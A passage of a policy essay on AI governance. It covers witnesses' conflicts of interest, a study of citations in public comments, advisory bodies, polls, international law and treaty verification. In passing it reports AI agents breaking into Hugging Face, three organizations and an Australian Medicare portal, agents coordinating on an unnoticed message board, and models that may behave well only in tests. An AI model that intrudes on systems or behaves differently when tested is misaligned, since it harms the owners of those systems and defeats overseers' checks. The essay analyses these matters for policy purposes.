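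People who build AI can be too close to it to judge its risks well. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many AI researchers enter the field because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among others who believe the same. People who think AI is that powerful can easily conclude that it is terribly dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the safety community as an echo chamber where a high P(doom) can show commitment. Closeness can also make people complacent, which may be why OpenAI's on-call team dismissed the June alert about its agents' message board.

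But people close to a machine may also know its faults better than anyone. After the Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how often a space shuttle would be lost. Working engineers, who were closer to the work, gave figures of around 1 in 100 flights, and managers gave 1 in 100,000. Over the whole program, NASA lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights, a rate far closer to the engineers' estimates.

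Dismissing builders as too close to the work would rule out their reassurances, such as LeCun's doubts about a takeover and Anthropic's "low" rating for its own model, as well as Hinton's warnings. It makes more sense to believe builders about what they have observed, especially if outsiders can check it, and to be more careful when they say what it means for the world. They have no advantage in judging how much danger the public should accept. OpenAI's witness in New York could tell the city council things about the company's models that nobody else in the room knew, but the witness's opinion that a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is unacceptable deserved no more weight than anyone else's.

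## Whose evidence reaches government, and how interests affect it

Expert witnesses can still have reasons to mislead Congress, or to believe what suits them. Almost everyone who testifies about AI has something at stake, but politicians tend to notice this only in their opponents. Supporters of strict rules point out that Nvidia sells chips, and opponents point out that a few rich donors pay for much of the safety movement. Both are right, so it is fairer to ask every witness the same questions: who pays them, what they would gain if Congress believed them, and whether they have disclosed these interests.

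### What each side stands to gain

| Witness | What they could gain or lose | What that interest would lead them to say |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Sales, investment and influence over the rules | Our models are safe, or so powerful that only a careful company should build them |
| Investors and chipmakers | The value of AI companies; chip sales | Rules would do more harm than good |
| Academics with company ties | Grants, shares and access to models | Congress should wait for more research |
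| Safety groups and the fellows their donors support | Grants, jobs and influence | The danger is large and urgent |
| Former employees | Shares in the old employer; a new career as a critic | Reassurance if they hold shares, alarm if they now live by sounding it |

Developers' motives are the hardest to judge, because they can profit from opposite messages. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes "safety-washing", in which company leaders warn of catastrophe and then present their own firm as the one to trust with AI. Developers' political spending is also divided. According to International Business Times Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* (2026), Anthropic gave at least $20 million to Public First, a political group that wants more regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future,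 which supports pro-AI candidates.

OpenAI now calls for mandatory national rules. But it also asked for regulation in 2023, while lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI law, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said at the time that OpenAI's requests always came with a qualifier, such as a threshold that exempted everything it was already selling. A company's support for "regulation" therefore means little until it backs a specific bill.

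Investors and chipmakers have simpler interests. A pause in training would directly reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Lau and colleagues report that Jensen Huang lobbied for months before the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Anyone in his position would probably oppose even wise limits on the industry.

Many academics depend on the same companies. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that a large majority of the computer science professors examined had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken money from them.

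Much of the money for AI safety research comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups and researchers working on advanced AI. It is also the main funder of the newsletter Transformer, which disclosed this in its article. A senator may hear from a think tank, a university group and a newsletter that all rely on the same donor.

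Personal ties are close too. METR, whose staff helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, began as a project of a research center founded by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. Transformer described Christiano as the head of safety at the American government's AI testing center and the husband of a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Its sources thought people in the field generally handled such conflicts of interest in good faith, but outsiders cannot easily check.

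Donors also pay for people to work in Congress. In the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society said that nonprofits connected to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, though he gave no source for the figure. In 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia also helped pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Any concern about funders' influence applies to both groups of fellows.

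### How much an interest should matter

A speaker's interests matter because they make some statements predictable, whether or not those statements are true. Suppose a developer would call a new model safe 95 percent of the time if it was safe and 80 percent of the time if it was dangerous. For a senator who thought the model 50 percent likely to be safe, the developer's reassurance should raise that estimate only to about 54 percent. The developer would say the model was dangerous 20 percent of the time if it was dangerous and 5 percent of the time if it was safe, so hearing that should raise her estimate of the probability of danger from 50 percent to 80 percent.

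American courts reason similarly. They normally exclude second-hand statements, but make an exception when the speaker is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to him that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it was true.

A developer's warnings about AI can serve its own interest, since talk of superintelligence can impress investors. Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three organizations deserves more weight than its general warnings, because admitting a specific failure embarrassed the company and invited lawsuits.

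When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later dropped the condition. He now runs the AI Futures Project, so his livelihood depends partly on people taking his forecasts seriously. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere in 2024, but it doesn't show that he was right.

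Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, a post on a conservative blog, raised the suspicion that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was a publicity stunt, since it coincided with a push for new rules. But Coxon reportedly left before his Anthropic shares vested, so a stunt would have cost him those shares. The better reason for caution is that he had worked at Anthropic for only six weeks. He could speak with more authority about OpenAI, where he had spent nearly three years.

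None of this applies to an argument whose steps a listener can check. Martin Casado's investment in AI doesn't change the accuracy of his examples of failed predictions about it. But a witness with a stake in the outcome also chooses which arguments to leave out. A senator can deal with that by also hearing from someone with the opposite interest, which works better than looking for a witness with no stake.

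### Five authors and their companies

The 2024 essay calling for evidence-based AI policy listed its seventeen authors by their universities. Casper and colleagues found that five of them also had ties to companies that future rules might affect. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president for AI research, and Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had between them co-founded World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl.

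Casper and colleagues record only one response, a disclaimer added to the essay in October 2024. The disclaimer acknowledged that several authors had "unlisted affiliations" and said they were expressing personal views. It did not name those authors or the companies, so a congressional aide still couldn't tell whose interests were involved.

The failure to disclose was a real fault in an essay written to influence policy. But Casper and colleagues go further than their evidence supports when they call the ties "conveniently hidden", since anyone could have found them with a quick search and they present no evidence that anyone meant to hide them. The ties also don't refute the essay's argument that a highly restrictive law needs strong evidence. Casper and colleagues reported no company ties for twelve of the seventeen authors, who signed the same text. In 2025, all seventeen also backed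 disclosure rules for major AI companies, which is at least not what you would expect from someone protecting those companies.

### How the safety community forms its beliefs

Shazeda Ahmed, a UCLA researcher on technology and politics, and several colleagues examined the AI safety field in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four places where this happens: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

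These activities reinforce one another. A student might join a reading group, get career advice from its members, take a job at an AI company and then read research on the community's forums. At each stage she meets people who already think AI could end humanity. Her trainers and funders may know each other, and she may later advise a legislator. If several people with this background tell a senator the same thing, the senator shouldn't treat their views as independent evidence.

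Transformer found similar problems. David Krueger, an AI safety professor and one of Casper's co-authors, has asked researchers outside universities why they don't publish in ordinary academic venues. One answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." A close-knit group can share results quickly, whereas peer review takes months. But researchers who expect AI to behave badly may read too much into ambiguous behavior, and colleagues who share that expectation are less likely to correct them.

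Companies distort research in the opposite direction. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. A former researcher there said that the bar for claims about AI's benefits was "much, much lower" than for discussing its downsides. The published evidence may therefore exaggerate some dangers and omit others, and these errors may not cancel out.

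Ahmed told Hendrix that the safety community lacks a culture of disclosure, and that she and her colleagues had seen forum users suggest playing down connections to effective altruism. This complaint is serious, and the answer, as with the complaint about the seventeen authors, is that people who try to influence policy should say who funds them.

The research describes how people came to hold a belief, which doesn't settle whether the belief is true; medical students also learn from people who agree with each other. Ahmed advised policymakers to work on present problems instead of what she called the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety, but the community's habits don't show that the danger isn't urgent. Her paper appeared in a special issue whose contributors reviewed one another's work. Jenna Burrell, one of its editors, said they did this partly because papers about power in AI had struggled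 to get published elsewhere. Safety researchers give much the same reason for building their own institutions.

### What commenters send to federal agencies

People with a stake in policy can reach government through public comments as well as hearings and fellowships. Before a federal agency adopts a rule, it usually has to publish a draft, let anyone comment on it and consider the comments. *Information capture* is a form of regulatory capture in which companies gain control over an agency's decisions by submitting more technical material than it or their opponents can match. AI companies seem well placed to do this because they know the most about their products.

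Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues at the University of Washington tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). They searched federal notices for terms such as "frontier model" and chose 40 dockets from ten agencies. A docket is the public file in which an agency collects comments on a proposal or a request for information. Each docket they chose strongly concerned AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report.

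The dockets held 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, about four-fifths of which came from individuals, and then removed mass mailings and files they couldn't read as text. That left 2,664 substantial comments, so the study describes organized and fairly determined commenters much better than the public.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then searched for sentences that cited a source, using different instructions for links, footnotes and reference lists. To check its work, the researchers marked up 101 comments by hand. The model found about 90 percent of the sentences with citations, and about 82 percent of the sentences it returned were correct. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal citations, government documents and websites. They used automatic rules where they could, and a second model and their own reading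 for the rest.

They also sorted commenters by type. The table shows how many citations each type's comments had relative to a business comment of the same length. A business comment of typical length had about four citations.

| Commenter | Citations compared with business |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society organizations | 2.3 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times |
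| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times |
| Individuals | 0.6 times |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the theory of information capture, because businesses did not flood agencies with more technical literature than everyone else.

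The result is informative, but it covers only citations, which are one form of evidence. A developer's report to an agency of how often its own model evades a safeguard may be the most useful fact in the docket, and it needs no citation. The comparison also counts companies separately from the trade associations that represent them. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did and government documents more than twice as often, so companies may leave careful sourcing to their associations.

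Commenters of every type cited themselves. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 56 percent cited work from their own organization, and 38 commenters produced 55 percent of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organizations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Among cited research articles, 40 percent of those from universities were self-citations, compared with 16 percent of those from businesses, which contradicts Tran and colleagues' statement that businesses most often refer to their own research. However, 64 percent of businesses' self-citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 percent for universities. That comparison rests on only 117 business self-citations, and the researchers treat it as a question for further research.

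They can't say whether any of this changed a regulator's mind. Many of the dockets never led to a rule, so there was no outcome to compare with the comments. The earlier studies they review disagree about how much influence commenters have. Some found that businesses had a disproportionate effect on final rules. Another examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the comment changed nothing in the binding text. Agencies may cite comments mainly to protect themselves in court. Businesses also have lobbyists, and a company that can meet with an official has less need to cite research in written comments.

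### Honest brokers and advocates

Tran and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from political scientist Roger Pielke Jr.'s *The Honest Broker* (2007). Pielke distinguishes an *issue advocate*, who uses her knowledge to promote a particular policy and so narrows a decision-maker's choices, from an *honest broker*, who widens or clarifies them. A computer scientist who asks Congress to pass the Sanders-Casar ban is an issue advocate. She would be an honest broker if she explained the benefits and drawbacks of a ban, an audit requirement and better cyber defenses, and left the choice to Congress. Pielke also describes a *science arbiter*, who answers factual questions and stays away from policy.

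Democracies need advocacy, and it isn't dishonest. Pielke is mainly concerned about advocates who present their policy preferences as if they followed from science. People on each side of the AI debate do this, for example when they say the evidence "requires" a pause or "doesn't justify" any new law. Both conclusions depend on how much risk someone will accept as well as on the evidence.

An honest broker has to set out policy options, including ones she may dislike. Tran and colleagues apply the term to civil society organizations because these groups cited every type of source more often than businesses did, but frequent citation doesn't show that a group does this. A campaign group can cite fifty sources in support of one bill, and the researchers admit that they did not record which policies a comment favored. Their data are still useful for showing who documents their claims.

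### Four official sources of advice

Governments have created several bodies to give them advice that doesn't come from an interested party. These bodies differ mainly in who controls them and what information they can access.

| Body | Who chooses its people | Access to AI systems | May it recommend policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair, Yoshua Bengio; about 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated an advisory panel | No right to test models; its writers rely mostly on published research | No |
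| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | The General Assembly appoints 40 experts from the secretary-general's list for three years | No right to test models or demand data | No; its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The Commerce Department | Tests models under voluntary agreements with developers | It can advise and write voluntary guidelines, but not binding rules |
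| UK AI Security Institute | The British science and technology department | Tests models, some before release, under voluntary agreements | It can advise ministers, but it isn't a regulator |

The two international bodies depend less on any one government, but they mostly see what companies and researchers choose to publish. The two national institutes can test models themselves, and the British one supplied some of this year's best evidence on how agents behave. But a developer that disliked their findings could stop cooperating. Both institutes also answer to departments that promote their country's AI industry. When the Commerce Department renamed the American center in 2025, it told the center to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That policy goal could make officials reluctant to publish results that foreign regulators would use.

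Barring a body from making recommendations doesn't make its members neutral either. Bengio, for example, signed the 2025 call for a conditional ban on superintelligence. He can still lead a fair summary of the evidence, and advisers nominated by governments can object to it. But if a company's chief scientist had led the report, critics would have mentioned his employer, and readers should know Bengio's position too.

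In Pielke's terms, the two international bodies are closest to science arbiters. They can tell Congress what researchers know, but not what each bill would do. Congress had its own honest broker, the Office of Technology Assessment, until it stopped funding the office in 1995. The office studied technical subjects and set out policy options without choosing among them. The Congressional Research Service does some of this work, but it has no laboratory for testing AI models.

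The House may instead rely on less formal advice. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members from both parties, plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. According to Lau and colleagues, it will draw on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. These contacts can answer quickly and may have seen the systems involved, but after an incident some of them would be explaining their own mistakes. The caucus would do better if it also heard from outside researchers and the victims.

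### What the public can decide

Most Americans have no expertise in AI, but they would bear the risks and pay for the precautions. An AP-NORC poll from September 2026 found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent at about the right speed and 8 percent too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

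These answers are not evidence that AI will escape control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would have been just as capable if 64 percent had said that AI was developing too slowly. A Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the pollsters brought up the film *Terminator*, but his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. On technical questions, Congress should listen to people who have tested the systems, even if those people are unpopular.

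Public opinion is relevant to how much risk is acceptable and what people would give up to reduce it, but most polls don't measure that trade-off. Nearly anyone would agree that humans should control AI if it didn't mean giving anything up. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, came closer to measuring the trade-off by covering both risks and benefits. Most respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but most also thought the country needed it to compete and expected medical and scientific breakthroughs. They wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely, which supports some kind of restraint more than a permanent ban.

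People are less sure who should be in charge. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 28 percent of voters chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress. Yet in a 2023 poll that Vox reported, 82 percent did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. Opinion may have changed, but the questions also differed, and a person can distrust companies and still think politicians would do worse.

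The midterm elections are harder to interpret. According to International Business Times Australia, an NBC exit poll found that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters expected AI to do more harm than good. Voters also approved 40 of 41 local and state measures to limit data centers, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

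Those votes were mostly about the data centers themselves. In the survey behind the Talking Points Memo article, conducted in August, 65 percent of 1,000 adults opposed having a data center in their community. When asked why, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. Democrats can fairly say that voters want Congress to deal with AI, but they can't claim a mandate for any particular law on loss of control.

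A *citizens' assembly* could find out more. Organizers choose people at random, let them question experts with opposing views and give them time to reach recommendations. In 2024 Belgium asked 60 randomly chosen residents what the European Union should do about AI. Meta and researchers at Stanford ran a larger exercise in 2023, with about 1,500 people in four countries, but it was about how chatbots should behave, and Meta had a stake in the answers. Neither exercise could bind a government.

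Congress could have such a panel hear the competing estimates of catastrophic risk, then ask what chance of catastrophe its members would accept in return for faster medical research, and how their answer would change if China did not slow down. Polls leave this choice out. A few hundred Americans couldn't speak for foreigners or for people not yet born, who would also bear the risk, but they would not own shares in an AI company or depend on a safety grant.

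## Whether international law requires or could impose limits on AI

An AI disaster that began in an American data center could also kill people in other countries, who can't vote in American elections. Their governments could argue that international law already requires states to limit the danger from AI, or they could try to create such a duty by treaty. A state that denies the duty exists today might still be willing to negotiate one.

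### The argument that a duty already exists

Druzin and colleagues, law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that states must already regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so uncertainty about a grave danger doesn't excuse inaction.
2. The right to life requires governments to protect people from threats, as well as not to kill them.
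3. Combined with precaution, that duty covers grave threats that nobody has proved.
4. AI may be such a threat, so states must regulate it, whoever develops it.

The fourth step puts the duty on governments because human rights law binds states. Druzin and colleagues concede that this law does not require private developers to take precautions. A set of United Nations principles says companies should respect human rights, but it is not legally binding.

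They compare the position with climate diplomacy in 1991, when Vanuatu's ambassador told negotiators that small islands could not wait for certainty: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." He was right about the danger, but governments responded by negotiating a new climate treaty, which they adopted the next year. His example therefore supports creating new law at least as much as it supports finding limits in existing law.

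### Precaution outside environmental law

The best-known statement of precaution is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. Druzin and colleagues stress its mandatory language, under which uncertainty "shall not be used" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. But the declaration isn't a treaty, and Principle 15 is about preventing "environmental degradation".

ITLOS, a court specializing in the law of the sea, examined the principle in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion on deep-sea mining. The judges called Principle 15 a "non-binding statement" that became binding for mining only because the mining regulations had adopted it. But they held that states sponsoring a mining company must be careful even where the regulations don't mention precaution. A sponsoring state breaks the law if it disregards "plausible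 indications of potential risks", even when the evidence is insufficient.

That standard would suit people worried about AI, because the incidents of 2026 are at least plausible indications of some risks. But it is hard to apply to AI, because the duty comes from a law-of-the-sea treaty that the United States has never joined, and it applies to states that formally sponsor a particular mining company. The judges saw only a "trend" toward making precaution part of customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

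The World Trade Organization (WTO) has been more cautious. In a 1998 case about a European ban on beef from cattle raised with growth hormones, its appeals body said that precaution, "at least outside the field of international environmental law, still awaits authoritative formulation". A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had yet settled the matter. Druzin and colleagues confine these doubts about precaution's legal status to footnotes and give more weight to legal scholars who see wide support for it. Extending precaution to dangerous technologies certainly has support, but they treat its disputed legal status as settled in the first step of their argument.

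The trade rulings are better evidence that states *may* act on uncertain science. In the hormones case, the appeals body accepted that a responsible government can rely in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources". Europe still lost, because it had not based its ban on a proper risk assessment. By analogy, a country that restricted foreign AI models could cite Geoffrey Hinton in its defense, but it would also need to base the restrictions on a proper risk assessment.

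### What the climate opinion adds

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. Such opinions aren't binding, but governments and other courts take them seriously. The judges confirmed that customary law requires states to prevent significant harm to the environment by acting with *due diligence*. A state must use the means reasonably available to it, but it doesn't break the law merely because harm occurs. Depending on the circumstances, due diligence can include assessing risks, consulting other states, enforcing suitable rules and taking precautionary measures.

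Several parts of the opinion support the argument about AI. The duty can apply before any harm has happened. The court also considers probability and severity together, so a smaller chance of a greater disaster can call for more care. According to Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025), a state that regulates private actors inadequately may breach its obligations. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* adds that states owe these climate duties to the international community as a whole, not just to their neighbors.

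However, the judges set a strict standard for the climate because they considered the risk "indisputably established" by the best available science. Nobody could say the same about the risk of extinction from AI. The judges treated precaution as part of due diligence and as one of several principles that *ICJ Advisory Opinion*, a summary by the environmental website Earth.Org, calls "guiding principles". They did not announce a separate duty to act against every unproven danger, and they stressed that a court can't anticipate law that nobody has made.

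The rule against harming other countries is older than environmental law, and its broader form may fit AI better than the environmental version. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. Australia could try a similar argument about the OpenAI agent that got into its Medicare portal. After this summer's disclosures, the US government could hardly claim it didn't know that American companies' agents sometimes break into foreign computers.

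Even that claim would be difficult, although it would concern something that has already happened. Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace, and in 2015 a UN group that included American and Chinese experts listed a version of it as a voluntary norm.

### The right to life

The second and third steps rely mainly on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that protects the right to life. The UN committee that monitors it says governments must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and that a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. Druzin and colleagues argue that this duty covers AI, because the committee has endorsed precaution against environmental dangers that threaten present and future generations.

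They also cite European cases about dangerous activities. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived nearby. An expert report had warned of the danger two years earlier. The European Court of Human Rights found Turkey responsible and said that governments must regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities. The case supports the second step well but the third step less, because chemists already understood methane.

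Other cases are less helpful than Druzin and colleagues suggest. They cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which people from low-lying islands complained about rising seas, because the committee considered threats 10 to 15 years away. The islanders won on other grounds, but the committee found no violation of their right to life, partly because those years gave Australia time to protect them. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from superintelligence.

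European judges have also required a "real and immediate risk" when someone complains that the police failed to protect a particular person. Druzin and colleagues reasonably reply that a test for individual murders doesn't suit dangers to a whole society.

Foreign victims would face a further difficulty because the covenant protects people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said a state can be responsible for environmental damage that its activities cause abroad, but the United States has never accepted that court's authority.

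Druzin and colleagues hope that campaigners will bring test cases, but it would be hard to bring one against either of the two leading AI powers. The United States joined the covenant in 1992 but declared that people could not rely on its rights directly in American courts, and it doesn't let individuals complain to the committee. China signed the covenant but never ratified it. Customary law also protects the right to life, but it doesn't give victims a court where they can bring a claim.

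### From a duty of care to a ban

Even if a court accepted all four steps, it would not have to conclude that states must ban superintelligence. European judges usually let governments choose how to protect life, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation for later work.

Druzin and colleagues say that states should keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their potential harms, including any threat of extinction. That would put the burden of proof on developers. They concede that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it in a 2010 dispute about pulp mills on the Uruguay River.

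Firm international limits on AI will require a treaty. Today, international law probably requires at most that a state take reasonable care: finding out what its developers are building, supervising dangerous work, warning countries at risk and cooperating with them. A law requiring tests, audits and incident reports might satisfy that duty even if the legislature had rejected a ban. Doing nothing would be harder to defend, especially for the United States and China, because due diligence demands more of states with greater capacity. But the legal authorities for even this limited duty come mostly from environmental law, and American law would leave Congress free to disregard the duty.

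### What governments have already agreed

The first binding treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union. Governments adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries that join the treaty must assess and reduce risks, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or ban.

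The convention's gaps matter for catastrophic risk. It leaves out national defense, lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly doesn't cover research on unreleased systems. Governments must apply its rules to public authorities but can deal with private companies in other ways. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three from Council of Europe members, and it still lacked them a year after it opened for signature. The Biden administration signed it in September 2024, but the United States hasn't ratified it.

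The European Union's AI Act is much stronger. It is regional law, but it applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, including American ones. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then:

- test the model, including by attacking it;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and intrusion.

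These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand changes, order a model off the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

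Druzin and colleagues say that the EU's AI Act doesn't directly address extinction or the possibility that AI could escape control. That was a little harsh even at the time, because the act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves and problems of control. In July 2025 the Commission also published a code of practice that tells developers to assess the risk of losing control. A better criticism is that the act excludes military systems and covers only models that reach the European market. A company that kept a dangerous model for its own use elsewhere might have no obligations under it.

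### What a treaty might limit

Campaigners and developers have proposed treaties that differ greatly in what they would restrict. The strictest detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at MIRI. Under this plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill, and monitor smaller runs down to 10²². Owners of clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep them in registered facilities. People could keep using existing AI, but governments would prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer.

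*Red lines* are narrower prohibitions on particular abilities or uses. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed several, including a rule that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, asking governments to reach an agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. That deadline is about to pass without an agreement.

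Developers have preferred an international agency that sets and checks standards. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that would oversee the most capable projects by inspecting systems, requiring audits and restricting deployment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also proposed a body modeled on the IAEA. Such proposals leave most of the hard decisions to whoever writes the standards.

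| Proposal | What states would promise | What inspectors would have to check | Hardest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | No large training runs and no research toward superintelligence | Where chips are and what they are computing | Research can take place on a few computers |
| Red lines | No AI with certain abilities, or no use of AI for certain purposes | How models behave in tests; how governments use them | A model may behave well only in tests, and armed forces won't open their systems |
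| OpenAI's agency | Safety standards for the largest projects | Test results, security, computing and energy use | States would first have to agree on the standards |

States can agree to some limits on AI without inspections. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can verify the other's promise, but neither has much reason to break it. States would be far more tempted to break a promise not to build superintelligence.

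### Counting chips and finding secret projects

Most plans for verification start with chips because they are the easiest part of AI development to count. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and nearly all of them are made by a single Taiwanese company that depends on machines from one Dutch supplier. Inspectors could register new chips at the factory and then check that their owners still had them. Chips already sold are harder to find. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

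An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 16 of them would need about five years to reach MIRI's limit, so exempting such small clusters seems safe for now. A thousand could reach it in about a month. They would use roughly as much electricity as a thousand American homes, and a government could easily hide them in an ordinary warehouse. A cluster of 100,000 would need as much power as a small city, which satellites and electricity records might reveal. A treaty could therefore catch the largest secret projects much more reliably than small violations of a strict limit.

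Inspectors would also need to know what the registered chips were doing. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would record the data and code for every training run. Inspectors could then take a sample of chips, repeat short stretches of the recorded training and check whether the fingerprints matched. This might expose a forbidden run without revealing the whole model to a rival government, but nobody has tried it between countries that distrust each other.

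Better training methods would gradually weaken any fixed limit on computation. Researchers at Epoch AI and their colleagues estimated in 2024 that such improvements cut the computation needed for a given ability by about two-thirds every year. If that continued, after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what now takes about 27 times as much. MIRI's draft restricts research partly for this reason, but research that needs only a few people and a whiteboard is much harder to inspect than a data center. Such a restriction would also give governments power over what scientists may study, which many people would oppose even if they feared superintelligence.

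Druzin and colleagues doubt that anyone can contain AI, since it "is code" and the barriers to developing it are falling. This is true of finished models, which people can copy in hours, but less true of training a new frontier model, which still takes enormous numbers of chips. A treaty would therefore have its best chance of containing a model before it is trained.

### Why a state might cheat

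A government's incentive to cheat on a treaty depends partly on whether it believes the warnings. Suppose a leader values a lasting halt at 0, sole control of superintelligence at 10 and catastrophe at −100. If her rival obeys the treaty and *p* is the chance that cheating ends in catastrophe, cheating is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*. She therefore prefers cheating to the halt when she thinks *p* is below about 9 percent.

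The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people disagree so much about whether a treaty could last. A leader who agreed with MIRI wouldn't secretly build something she expected to kill her. She would mainly need assurance that others wouldn't build it by mistake. A leader who agreed with Yann LeCun would think *p* was tiny and might cheat whenever she expected to get away with it. Stopping her would take inspections and penalties that deterred her, or better evidence that changed her mind. The usual argument about China assumes that its leaders think this way, but Americans have the same temptation.

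### Whose treaty would it be?

The United States and China could reach a useful agreement by themselves, because they have most of the leading developers. But the rest of the world would also bear the risk, and might lose cheaper medicine or faster growth if the agreement halted AI development. A 2024 report from the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none.

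The UN has created a new scientific panel on AI and a forum where every member can discuss the technology, but neither can bind governments. The Security Council can, and in 2004 it used Resolution 1540 to order every state to adopt laws to keep terrorists from getting weapons of mass destruction. It could pass a comparable resolution on AI without a treaty, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto it. Such a resolution would also mean that the Council's 15 members were making law for nearly 200 countries.

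### Nuclear weapons and the ozone layer

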